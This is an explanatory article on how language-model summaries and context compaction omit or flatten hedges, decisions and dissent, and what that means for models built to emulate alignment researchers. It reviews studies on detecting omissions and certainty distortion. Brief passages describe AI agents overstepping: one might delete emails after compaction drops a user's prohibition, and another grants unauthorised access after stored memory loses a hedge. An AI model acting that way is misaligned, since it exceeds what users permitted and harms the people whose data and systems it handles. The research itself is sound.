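# What language-model summaries leave out, and which losses would erase an emulated researcher

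## What a summary replaces when it stands in for a researcher

Automatic summarization uses software to shorten a text while keeping what a reader needs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent summaries of almost anything, but they tend to lose the same things: hedges, limits on claims, minority views, material from certain positions in the text, and the writer's own voice. Someone who wants the gist of a news story may never miss them. The loss is more serious when a summary replaces a person's record (their writings, interviews, notes, working logs, and anything else kept of them) and a model must then act in that person's place using only the summary.

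An emulated researcher is a language model set up to think and answer as one particular researcher would. The emulation can be no more accurate than the material it works from.

### Why copy a researcher

Much of the interest in emulating researchers comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some people in the field fear that AI is advancing faster than their own work, and they propose to add researchers by copying existing ones. Uploading a researcher's mind is beyond present technology. A cruder substitute is to collect everything a researcher has written, train the best available language model further on it ("fine-tuning"), and repeat the process when a better model comes out. Proponents have suggested starting with the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment.

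In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, johnswentworth, an alignment researcher, briefly makes the case for simulating people like him. The copies should do no worse than the originals would have done, they can run faster than real time, and a model that imitates people has aims about as good as theirs, provided that training instils the aim it rewards. He then spends most of the post on the limits. A copy is useful for producing the papers its original has not yet written, and to do that the model must go well beyond the text it has. If he is right, the copy needs not only the researcher's past conclusions but also whatever produced them, such as how the person frames a problem and what makes them distrust a result.

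Gwern, an essayist and independent researcher, has a different motive in *Guardian Angels* (2026). He wants a model that emulates a single user's personality, values and preferences, so that it can work and screen messages on that user's behalf. He reports that current models imitate him badly, even though few people have published more writing for a model to learn from. GPT-3 seemed to him to capture him better in 2020 than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026. He blames the later training that gives every chatbot the same assistant personality. This is one writer's impression of how well models imitate him.

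### What people have built

*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes one attempt in detail. Turchin and Sitelew use the word "sideloading" for building a model of a living person out of a book-length prompt, which the person then corrects. The language model itself is not changed. The word comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, whose hero tries to leave his son a working model of himself.

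Their method ranks facts about a person by how well they predict what that person will say or do. Age, birthplace and mother tongue predict a great deal, the name of a literature teacher very little, and a forgotten phone number nothing. The builder writes down the most predictive facts first, at least a hundred and preferably five hundred, and puts them in the prompt, where the model takes all of them into account in every answer. Less predictive memories go into a separate file that the model searches when a question calls for them, because a minor memory placed among the main facts turns up in far too many answers. The builder then tests the copy by asking it questions, and adds facts where it gets the person's life wrong and rules or style samples where it sounds wrong.

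Turchin was the main test subject. After about a month of work, he judged that his copy got 70 percent of facts right and about 20 percent of what he calls "vibe", his style and personality. He scored it near zero on "brilliant insights", new ideas of the kind he might have had himself. He also estimated that the files held about a tenth of the memories he could in principle write down, though perhaps 70 percent of the important ones. Turchin made these estimates himself, using 2024 models, and models have improved enormously since.

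His list of failures may stay useful longer than the grades. The copy sometimes gave a simpler and less sophisticated version of him, which he calls "banalization". On hard questions it could drop the role and answer as an ordinary AI assistant. At other times, stereotypes about men of his age and nationality overrode the file and made the copy coarser than he is. In all of these cases, the answer moved toward the model's own expectations. Where the record has a gap, the model will most likely fill it with its default answer, the one it gives when told nothing about the person. The copy will then usually say something plausible that the researcher does not think, instead of leaving the question unanswered.

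*Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI clones of specific people, addresses a related failure, in which a model matches a population but not the individual. Its review of earlier work reports that fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while methods that retrieve or remember the person's own material did better on opinions and preferences. This suggests that a copy's opinions depend heavily on the text it can consult while answering, and a summary shortens that text.

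### How summaries get in

A language model can consult only a limited amount of text at once. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of one million tokens.

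A million tokens is the length of several long books, but one person's papers can be longer. In 2024, Turchin's file of facts was about 300,000 tokens long, and his file of memories, mostly fifteen years of diaries, was about 800,000. Many models that year could take only a shortened version of the facts file and none of the memories file. Today's million-token window would hold either file but not both, and it would leave out his fiction, articles and chat logs. Gwern also finds windows of millions of tokens far too small for a lifetime of relevant text, such as every book a person has read and every email that matters. Filling the window is also unwise, because accuracy and recall get worse as the text in it grows, which Anthropic calls "context rot".

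The usual remedy for a long conversation or a long piece of work is compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the older turns give way to a summary that the model itself writes, which makes room in the window and keeps the text in use short. Anthropic's *Compaction*, an earlier version of the page, sets out the steps:

1. The software notices that the text has passed a set length.
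2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The model carries on from the summary, and later requests drop everything that came before it.

The default length was 150,000 tokens, so a model with a million-token window could begin summarizing when the window was 15 percent full. But the testing tool published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, starts summarizing at 90 percent by default. An emulated researcher on a long project would go through this many times, and after the first time, the model would be summarizing text that already included a summary.

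The contents of a summary depend partly on the prompt. Under the default prompt on the Anthropic page, the model should write down anything that would help it continue its task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." That suits a programming job. A model that interprets the prompt broadly might also record a researcher's doubts and the reasons behind a choice, but the wording doesn't require them. Developers can replace the prompt with their own, and Anthropic recommends doing so when the default summary drops something needed in a later turn, but it is hard to know in advance what will be needed. Gwern gives the example of a user who tells a model not to delete any emails. If compaction removes that instruction, the model no longer has a reason not to delete them.

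Summarizing also happens before any work starts, when somebody writes a profile to use in place of the full record. Turchin's file of facts is one such profile, which he wrote himself and which is about 500 pages long. The memory features of commercial chatbots are at the other extreme, and Gwern describes them as storing scraps such as the user's home city.

### An example record

The six lines below are an invented excerpt from a researcher's working log. The researcher is testing a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect whether the model is lying.

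1. "I'd put maybe 30% on the probe result holding up outside the two models we tried."
2. "In 41 of 60 runs on the two small models, the probe flagged the planted lie."
3. "Most of the group think it reads belief; I still think it reads the prompt's tone."
4. "I dropped the larger-dataset plan because it would hide the failure I want to see."
5. "Before trusting a metric I look for a case it should fail on."
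6. "Next step: rerun with shuffled labels by Friday."

The summary is invented too:

> The probe detects lies in small models. Most of the group think it reads belief. Next step: rerun with shuffled labels by Friday.

It cuts 84 words to 23, it reads well, and a colleague who had to take over the project on Thursday could use it.

### Support and coverage

The obvious way to check a summary is to take each of its statements and look for it in the source. Support is the share of a summary's statements that the source bears out:

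support = statements the source bears out ÷ all statements in the summary

The invented summary scores very well on support. Its second and third sentences come almost word for word from lines 3 and 6. A strict checker might reject the first, which replaces 41 runs out of 60 with "detects" and generalizes from two models to small models. Common rules for human checkers are more lenient. Under the annotator instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence is still consistent with its source if it omits some or all of the specific details, or replaces a precise term with a broader one, as long as it keeps the original meaning. By that standard all three sentences are consistent with the source, so the summary's support is 100 percent.

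Coverage runs the other way, from the source to the summary. It is the share of the source's listed points that the summary still conveys:

coverage = listed points the summary conveys ÷ all points listed from the source

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same fraction under the name "completeness", and adds a warning about the list. Different models split the same articles into different numbers of claims, about 14 on average for one and 22 for another, and a short list of broad claims can give the same summary a higher score. The example record behaves in the same way. Count each line as one point, be generous about partial matches, and the summary conveys three of six. A finer list has twelve points:

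- Line 1 has the doubt about other models and the figure of 30 percent.
- Line 2 has the flagged lies, the count of 41 in 60, and the two small models.
- Line 3 has the group's view and the researcher's own.
- Line 4 has the dropped plan and the reason for dropping it.
- Line 5 has the habit of looking for a case that a metric should fail on.
- Line 6 has the rerun and its deadline.

The summary conveys four of these: the flagged lies, the group's view, the rerun and the deadline. Coverage has fallen from a half to a third even though the summary is unchanged, so a coverage figure means little without the list used to calculate it.

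On either list, the invented summary is fully supported but omits a great deal, and this happens in real summaries too. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which deals with long documents that combine text and tables, uses the term "grounded omission" for output that stays true to its source but covers little of what matters in it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that checks of support miss this problem because an omitted fact leaves no words in the summary to verify. They name decisions, qualifications, quantities and conditions as things a well-supported summary can lack. The invented summary lacks a decision (line 4), a qualification (line 1) and a quantity (line 2).

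The losses take two forms, omission and flattening. An omission leaves out something the source says, as happened with lines 1, 4 and 5. Flattening keeps the content but evens out its strength, limits, dissent or voice. Line 2 was flattened into a confident sentence about small models. Line 3 shows both losses, because the summary leaves out the researcher's own view and keeps only the opinion of the people the researcher disagrees with.

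### Which third to keep

Every summary omits something, so a low coverage figure is not in itself a problem. A short text might still capture much of a person. Gwern suspects that the main differences between individuals, in personality or moral values, would take up only kilobits if encoded the right way. Turchin and Sitelew make a similar assumption when they put the most predictive facts first. None of them has shown that this works for a researcher's judgment, but another invented summary of the same six lines makes it plausible: "Gives the probe result 30% beyond two models. Thinks it reads tone, unlike the group. Tests metrics on cases they should fail."

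The second summary is one word shorter than the first. The record supports every sentence in both, and each conveys four of the twelve points, but they have none of those points in common. The second would be useless to the colleague taking over on Thursday because it never mentions the rerun, but it would be much more useful than the first to a model that has to answer as the researcher. If someone asked that model whether the probe will work on a third system, the first summary would give it every reason to say yes, whereas the researcher's answer was "probably not."

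For an emulated researcher, the worrying losses are the person's departures from the default answer, because the model cannot reconstruct them once they are gone. The following sections check the first summary one loss at a time.

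## Finding what is missing from a summary

To find what a summary leaves out, a reader has to go through the source line by line and look for each line in the summary. They can check an invented claim by searching the source for it, but they can't search for an omission because they don't know what is missing.

Few people will check a summary for omissions against a record of several thousand pages. A second language model could do it, but language models are much worse at noticing deletions from a text than additions, which they are good at noticing.

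### Deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with a simple test. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. A short conventional program would have found every missing line. The models were scored on F1, which combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were right. A perfect score is 100. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71. GPT-4.1 averaged 49, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 96 on number sequences to 40 on code.

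Three of the models also took the reverse test, in which the copy had extra lines about Harry Potter characters:

| Model | Poems, added lines | Poems, deleted lines | Code, added lines | Code, deleted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

The three models averaged 96 on added lines and 39 on deleted ones. The choice of additions may explain part of the gap, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in a piece of code.

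Fu and colleagues blame attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. For each position in the text, the model computes a "query", compares it with the "keys" at the other positions available to it, and draws most on the positions whose keys match best. An added line has keys to match, but a deleted line has none because it is no longer in the text. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude's average rose from 67 to 83, GPT-4.1-mini's from 36 to 52, and Llama's from 40 to 62, though all three still missed a good deal. The gains fit the explanation, but the marker also shows where to look, which would make the task easier whatever the cause.

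Models have improved a lot since then. In June 2026 the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had 2025 models at the top, so it gave no figures for current ones. A current model that can run code would probably write the short program and get everything right.

Related tests suggest that the weakness persists beyond the 2025 models. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with a wrong item added and some with a right item missing. In one version, the model had all 15 candidate words and a mechanical rule for which ones belonged, so it only had to scan them. It noticed wrong items more often than it raised false alarms on correct lists, but its hits on missing items were no more frequent than its false alarms. Similarly, *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on images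 from which an essential part of an object had been edited out. On average, they correctly answered that the part was not visible only 51 percent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 70 percent.

### Judges and clinical notes

AbsenceBench deletes exact pieces of a text and shows the model both the original and the edited version. Omissions from a summary are harder to find, because a summary rewords everything and there is no complete version of it to compare against. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested this harder case on the notes that AI "scribes" write from conversations between doctors and patients. The usual check is an "LLM judge", another language model that compares the note with the transcript and points out any faults.

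A fair test needs notes known to lack a particular fact. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes written by clinicians and found that every one differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. More than half of the discrepancies were missing facts, so the notes could not serve as the standard of completeness. The team therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and repaired each note to match it. They then made copies with a single change each, which gave 500 pairs of a repaired note and an altered copy. Of the copies, 298 lacked a fact and 202 had something added or altered.

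Their main measure asks how often a judge gives the altered copy a worse mark than the repaired note:

paired discrimination = (pairs in which the altered copy scores lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

Fox and colleagues built eight judges by combining three choices: whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note or also looks for important omissions, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or eight times with the results combined. On a measure where guessing gets 0.5, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The highest omission score came from the judge with the most favorable option for all three choices.

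In practice, a judge sees one note and must decide whether to flag it. Its detection rate, the share of incomplete notes it flags, means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of complete notes it flags. A judge that was told to look for omissions and answered yes or no eight times flagged 42 percent of the incomplete notes and 32 percent of the complete ones. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3 percent of the incomplete notes and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be noise.

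The eight designs differ in the remedies most people would try first, and Fox and colleagues tried two more. First, they reworded the prompt of a judge that their company already used in its products, which included the line "omissions are NOT errors." Deleting the line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16 to 26 percent, but the judge still flagged 12 percent of complete notes. Second, they tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its improvements disappeared on notes that it had not used in the search.

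Physicians may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors and about the same share of planted omissions.

Fox and colleagues got these negative results without letting any of these judges reason before answering, a setup a company might choose to save money. When they gave a plain judge a large reasoning budget, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Anyone checking a researcher's profile can afford that budget and should expect somewhat better results than the eight designs achieved. However, more reasoning also improved the detection of added content, so the gap between detecting omissions and detecting additions did not close.

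### Listing the facts first

What helped most was changing the question. "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing to look up. "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" does. Fox and colleagues turned the first kind of question into many of the second kind with a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model lists the facts that matter, using only the transcript. It never sees the note, so gaps in the note cannot influence the list. The lists had about 39 facts each.
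2. Another call drops facts that are duplicates or lack support, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. For each fact, a model answers whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The flag names the fact.

The other version puts the procedure into a single prompt. The winning prompt from GEPA's first search already contained instructions to list the facts in the transcript and then check them one by one. It looked useless because the judge could not follow those instructions without room to reason. With a reasoning budget, the same prompt became the best detector in the study. The table compares the two versions with ordinary judges.

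| Method | Notes with an omission that it flags | Complete notes that it flags | What the flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gives scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Best judge that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | A verdict |
| List-then-check pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its grade |
| List-then-check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score below 10 |

Both versions do better on critical facts. The pipeline caught 40 percent of these omissions and the single prompt caught 59 percent. The pipeline cost $0.45 a note and the single prompt about $0.05. For a person's record, I expect most builders to prefer the pipeline because it identifies the missing fact, so they know what to put back.

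The list alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the finished list but still asked for one overall score, discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

How the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 2.7 times as many omissions as a threshold on coverage. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes coverage, which averaged 95.3 percent for complete notes and 92.9 percent for notes with an omission. A profile of a researcher could likewise reach 97 percent coverage while lacking the one belief that distinguishes the researcher from others.

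The pipeline's coverage score is poor at spotting additions (0.66, against 0.94 for the best ordinary judge) because an invented claim does not lower coverage, so a support check still has to run beside it. The thresholds also failed to carry over to 261 notes from commercial scribes, which lacked more facts than the test notes did. Among these notes, the pipeline flagged 22 percent of those that an earlier panel had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44 percent, although some of the flagged notes may have had real omissions that the panel missed. But when the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it identified the confirmed fact about three times in four. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline themselves, but they have released the test notes and prompts for others to check.

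Both versions fail to detect when the main statement of a fact is missing but a restatement remains elsewhere in the note. About a third of the facts in the repaired clinical notes appeared in more than one place, and 57 of the test notes had this kind of omission. The pipeline flagged none of the 57, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce anyway.

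In 55 of the 61 pairs in the whole collection where the note still contains the fact, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a reader who consults only the relevant part would not see it. How much this matters for an emulated researcher depends on how the model uses the summary. A model that has the whole profile in its context window can still find the restatement, but one that searches a file and retrieves one passage at a time may retrieve a confident statement of a result and miss the doubt recorded three headings later.

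### The example record, line by line

The six lines of the example record can serve as the list. A check of the first invented summary against them gives this:

| Line of the record | What remains in the summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 30 percent chance of holding up elsewhere | Nothing | Absent |
| 2. 41 of 60 runs on two small models | "The probe detects lies in small models" | Partial |
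| 3. The group's view, and the researcher's own | The group's view | Partial |
| 4. Dropped the larger-dataset plan, and why | Nothing | Absent |
| 5. Looks for a case that a metric should fail on | Nothing | Absent |
| 6. Rerun with shuffled labels by Friday | The whole line | Full |

Of the six lines, one survives whole in the summary (17 percent) and three leave at least some trace (50 percent). Either figure is a fair measure of coverage, so anyone who reports one has to say how they counted partial matches.

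Support looks much better, even under a strict check. Two of the three sentences pass, or 67 percent, and only the sentence about the probe fails. But this score doesn't show that the summary leaves out lines 1, 4 and 5.

"Partial" applies equally to a line that lost a number and to a line that lost the researcher's opinion. Changes in certainty or scope need separate measures. The check also depends on somebody having written the point down. Line 5 states a habit outright, so the habit is easy to list. Many researchers never describe their habits, and a habit that shows only across a hundred separate decisions will not appear on any list of single statements.

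### Two other ways to find omissions

Karkehabadi and colleagues look for omissions by changing the source. Their method, COVERAGE-TRACE, uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every next word, and so can measure how probable a finished summary is, given a source. The method replaces one fact in the source with a false alternative, leaves the summary alone, and measures the change:

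Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary contains the fact, it contradicts the altered source and becomes less probable, so Δ is large. If the summary omits the fact, Δ should be close to zero. In one source, nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, and the method changed "nearly three quarters" to two thirds, one half and one third in turn. A summary that repeated "nearly three quarters" lost more probability than one with "a large share". In the example record, changing 30 percent to 90 percent in line 1 should leave the first summary about as probable as before, which would expose the omission.

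The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with the fact and one without it. The score was AUROC, the chance that the method rates a summary without the fact as more likely to have omitted it than a summary with the fact. Guessing would again score 0.5. Across four small open models the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, while the best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. In a simpler version with one replacement per fact, it did best on quantities (0.89), less well on qualifications (0.77), and worst on the reasons for decisions (0.72), which anyone trying to preserve a researcher's reasoning would need. Each of these groups had only 20 to 24 pairs.

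A larger problem is that the method also reacts to wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source changes the probability of a summary that says "simple", although the meaning is the same. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such rewording, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, which leaves little or no advantage over comparing texts. The method also needs token probabilities, and someone must first choose which fact to test. It could be useful as a second check on a few beliefs that a builder already knows are important.

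In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) try to automate the choice of facts to check for. Hospital doctors have summarized patients' stays for decades, and each summary shows what its writer thought worth keeping. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital stays with 2.9 million sentences of notes and had GPT-5-mini label each sentence by whether the doctor's summary reflected it. They then trained a small model to predict those labels. For a new patient, the small model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include, and a language model checks the AI-written summary for each one and marks any that are missing as candidate omissions.

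Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary for OmitEHR, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance directly. OmitEHR cost $0.03 to $0.13 a summary, about a sixth as much. The review measured how many of OmitEHR's suggestions were good, but not how many omissions it missed. Counting those would have meant reading about 580 sentences per patient.

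The approach would be risky to use on a researcher's record. A model trained on many researchers' abstracts would learn what researchers usually keep. Abstracts seldom mention abandoned plans or private probability estimates, so the model would rank lines 1 and 4 of the example record near the bottom. Training on enough of one person's own summaries would help the model learn what that person emphasizes. But people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and their lifelong habits of reasoning may seem most obvious.

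### What counts as important

All of these methods depend on somebody's judgment of importance, and such judgments vary. In the OmitEHR review, at least one doctor confirmed 141 of the candidates, but both confirmed only 71. Models are no more consistent. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the same 171 details, the models gave the same grade 66 percent of the time, but most of that agreement could have been due to chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

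With written instructions it rose to 0.66. Under these instructions, a fact is critical if an error in it would change what the next clinician does or remove a safety net, supporting if the error would only make the note a weaker record, and peripheral otherwise. The comparison between the two figures is imperfect because different pairs of models graded different sets of facts. Still, the difference is large, and a clinician from outside the study who applied the same instructions to 12 findings matched the existing grade on 9 and was one grade away on the other 3.

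Summaries are meant to leave things out, so an omission is a fault only if the summary needed the fact for its purpose. Fox and colleagues test whether facts from the transcript reach the note, but they accept that a good concise note can leave some of them out. Their results support this. When they widened the pipeline's rule to cover supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59 percent of omissions but also flagged 36 percent of the complete notes.

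The clinical instructions were written only to help the next clinician act. The nearest equivalent of that clinician in the example is the colleague who takes over the probe on Thursday. That colleague needs line 6, which the summary keeps in full, and could do the rerun without knowing lines 1, 4 or 5. The summary might well pass under a rule that flags only missing critical facts.

For an emulated researcher, the question would have to be whether a model that has only the summary would answer or choose differently from the person. Without line 1, the model will probably be too confident about other systems. Without line 4, it may well suggest a larger dataset, which is common advice but is what the researcher rejected. Without line 5, it may trust a metric that the researcher would have tried to break. Once Friday has passed, the model will learn almost nothing about the person from the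 rerun in line 6. The verdicts in the table stay the same, but the summary now fails on three lines.

A line can also be critical to a laboratory but matter little for preserving the researcher. Suppose the log had a seventh line, "Always save the random seed so that we can repeat the run." A laboratory would need that instruction, but a summary meant to preserve the researcher could omit it and lose almost nothing, because any capable model would save the seed anyway.

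Nobody has yet tested whether human or machine graders would agree on what is important in this sense, and the kappa of 0.18 is a reason to write down their instructions before asking them. A builder can answer part of the question without graders by asking the model about the probe without giving it any record and checking which lines it fills in correctly.

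## Checking whether hedges keep their strength

A summary can keep the topic of a claim but change what its author believed, so each claim that survives needs a second check on its wording. If the first invented summary had said "The probe may work on other models," a checker going down the list would mark line 1 of the example record as at least partly present, because the sentence mentions other models. But the researcher thinks the result probably won't hold on other models.

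### How a sentence carries certainty

Writers can soften a claim in several ways. They can hedge openly with a word such as "may" or "probably". They can use a weak verb such as "suggest" or "appear", which indicates some evidence without committing them to the conclusion the way "show" or "prove" would. They can also use a phrase such as "according to" or "I think" to attribute the claim to somebody who could be wrong. A model can remove any of these without changing the subject of the sentence.

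Deleting a hedge leaves a sentence that sounds fairly confident, even without words like "I'm positive." *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people rated for confidence from 0 to 100. A date introduced with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55, a plain statement that a meeting happened in South Carolina averaged 78, and a sentence that began "I'm positive that" averaged 90. The comparison is rough because the sentences are about different things.

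Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, proposes testing whether a claim has changed by looking for a situation that the original allows and the new version rules out. For example, changing "the effect may persist" to "the effect will persist" rules out the possibility that the effect disappears. A checker can spot this change without knowing whether the effect persisted.

### Three rewordings of line 1

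Here is line 1 with three rewordings, each more certain than the last that the probe will work elsewhere:

| Wording | What has changed | Likely answer about a third model |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd put maybe 30% on the probe result holding up outside the two models we tried." | Nothing | Probably not |
| "The probe result may hold up outside the two models." | The number and the "I" have gone | It could go either way |
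| "The results suggest that the probe will work on other models." | The sentence now leans toward yes | Probably |
| "The probe works on other models." | No doubt remains | Yes |

Kaliutau's test catches only the last rewording, because the other two still allow the probe to fail. For a belief held at 30 percent, a checker also has to estimate what odds a reader would infer from the sentence. By that standard even "may" is a loss, because readers can't tell from it that the researcher expects failure. "The probe won't work on other models" errs in the other direction, because the researcher sees only a 70 percent chance of failure.

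The safest way to summarize a numerical probability is to copy the number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models simulated forecasts and asked them to pick a phrase for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when given the same forecast again, but their phrases matched the probabilities poorly. They did even worse at describing how uncertain a forecast was. Supplying the exact figures in the prompt did not solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

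### Measuring certainty distortion

The most detailed measurements of this loss come from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They study certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds when a model rewords it and was meant to keep its meaning. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, the change for one pair of texts is

δ = c(reworded text) − c(original text)

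Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It has an upward part, where δ is positive and the claim sounds more certain, and a downward part, where δ is negative.

Scoring each text separately and subtracting did not work well. One older classifier gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly:

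1. The judge sees the texts as Text A and Text B, with no sign of which is the original.
2. It goes through the signs of certainty in each, then picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. It does the comparison again with the texts in the opposite order.
4. If both answers point the same way, the milder one counts. If they contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie.

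To check the judge, 129 people compared the same kinds of texts, 20 pairs each from a set of 240. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa) of about 0.25. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical participant's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is thus a reasonable substitute for an average reader, although readers do not agree on small differences.

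### How often models change certainty

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased all of them. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist would, and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a change in certainty.

| Model | Findings, paraphrase | Findings, news | X-rays, paraphrase | X-rays, plain language |
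|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

These rates include slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge labeled clearly different, the rates for news fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent. Some of the slight changes may be noise. In an early trial, a version of the judge detected a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain.

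The direction of the changes is harder to attribute to noise. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised it about as often as they lowered it on scientific findings, and Llama lowered it more often on X-ray sentences. On news, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it when only clear changes were counted.

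The models misstated the certainty of tentative claims most often. Among the quarter of scientific findings that sounded least certain, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent. The same models lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the most confident quarter. Line 1 of the example record and most private guesses in a working log would belong in the tentative group.

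Bigger models were not reliably better. On news, distortion fell from 74.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 scored 46.1 percent, slightly worse than its smallest version. GPT-5.4 mostly erred toward doubt, raising certainty in only 15.1 percent of cases. On X-ray paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 did about as badly as Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that a more capable model keeps hedges.

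### Whole documents and summaries

Paraphrasing one sentence is easier than summarizing a log. Belem and colleagues came closer to testing log summaries with 500 academic abstracts and the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The models either paraphrased the abstracts or summarized them in one sentence. The judge first matched the claims in each original and its rewritten version, then compared their certainty. In the abstracts, between 15 and 25 percent of matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In the X-ray reports, only 2 to 5 percent of sentences did.

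This evidence is weaker than the results for single sentences. Belem and colleagues tested the medical version of the judge on 160 pairs with known changes, but they used the same pairs to improve its instructions. They had no set of pairs with known changes for the abstracts. They also report the abstract tasks together, with no separate figure for summaries.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested summaries directly, using 1,200 clinical documents. A rule-based program labelled 9,184 findings in the documents with one of five levels of certainty, ranging from definitely absent, through "probable" and "possible", to something a doctor wanted to check. Three models then wrote summaries for a clinician taking over the patient. The summaries mentioned 50 to 55 percent of the findings. Of these, 43 to 46 percent kept their original level and 38 to 42 percent became definite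 statements, so fewer than one in four of all the findings reached the summary with their certainty unchanged. These figures are approximate, because the program's labels were only 82 percent accurate in a sample that two of the team checked. The models were also small or, by 2026, somewhat old.

Losing a hedge can change later decisions. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two memory tools that turn conversations into stored facts for an AI agent. In his test sessions, somebody mentioned early on that Alice was an administrator. She later lost that role, but the tool wasn't given that information. Both tools stored her promotion as a plain fact every time, and an agent that relied on the memory then wrongly granted about 70 percent of requests for access. In another test, Kwon put the memory directly into the prompt and varied its wording. With "Alice's clearance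 is admin", five models wrongly granted 81 percent of requests. With "probably an admin", two Claude models wrongly granted none and the other three models 24 to 40 percent.

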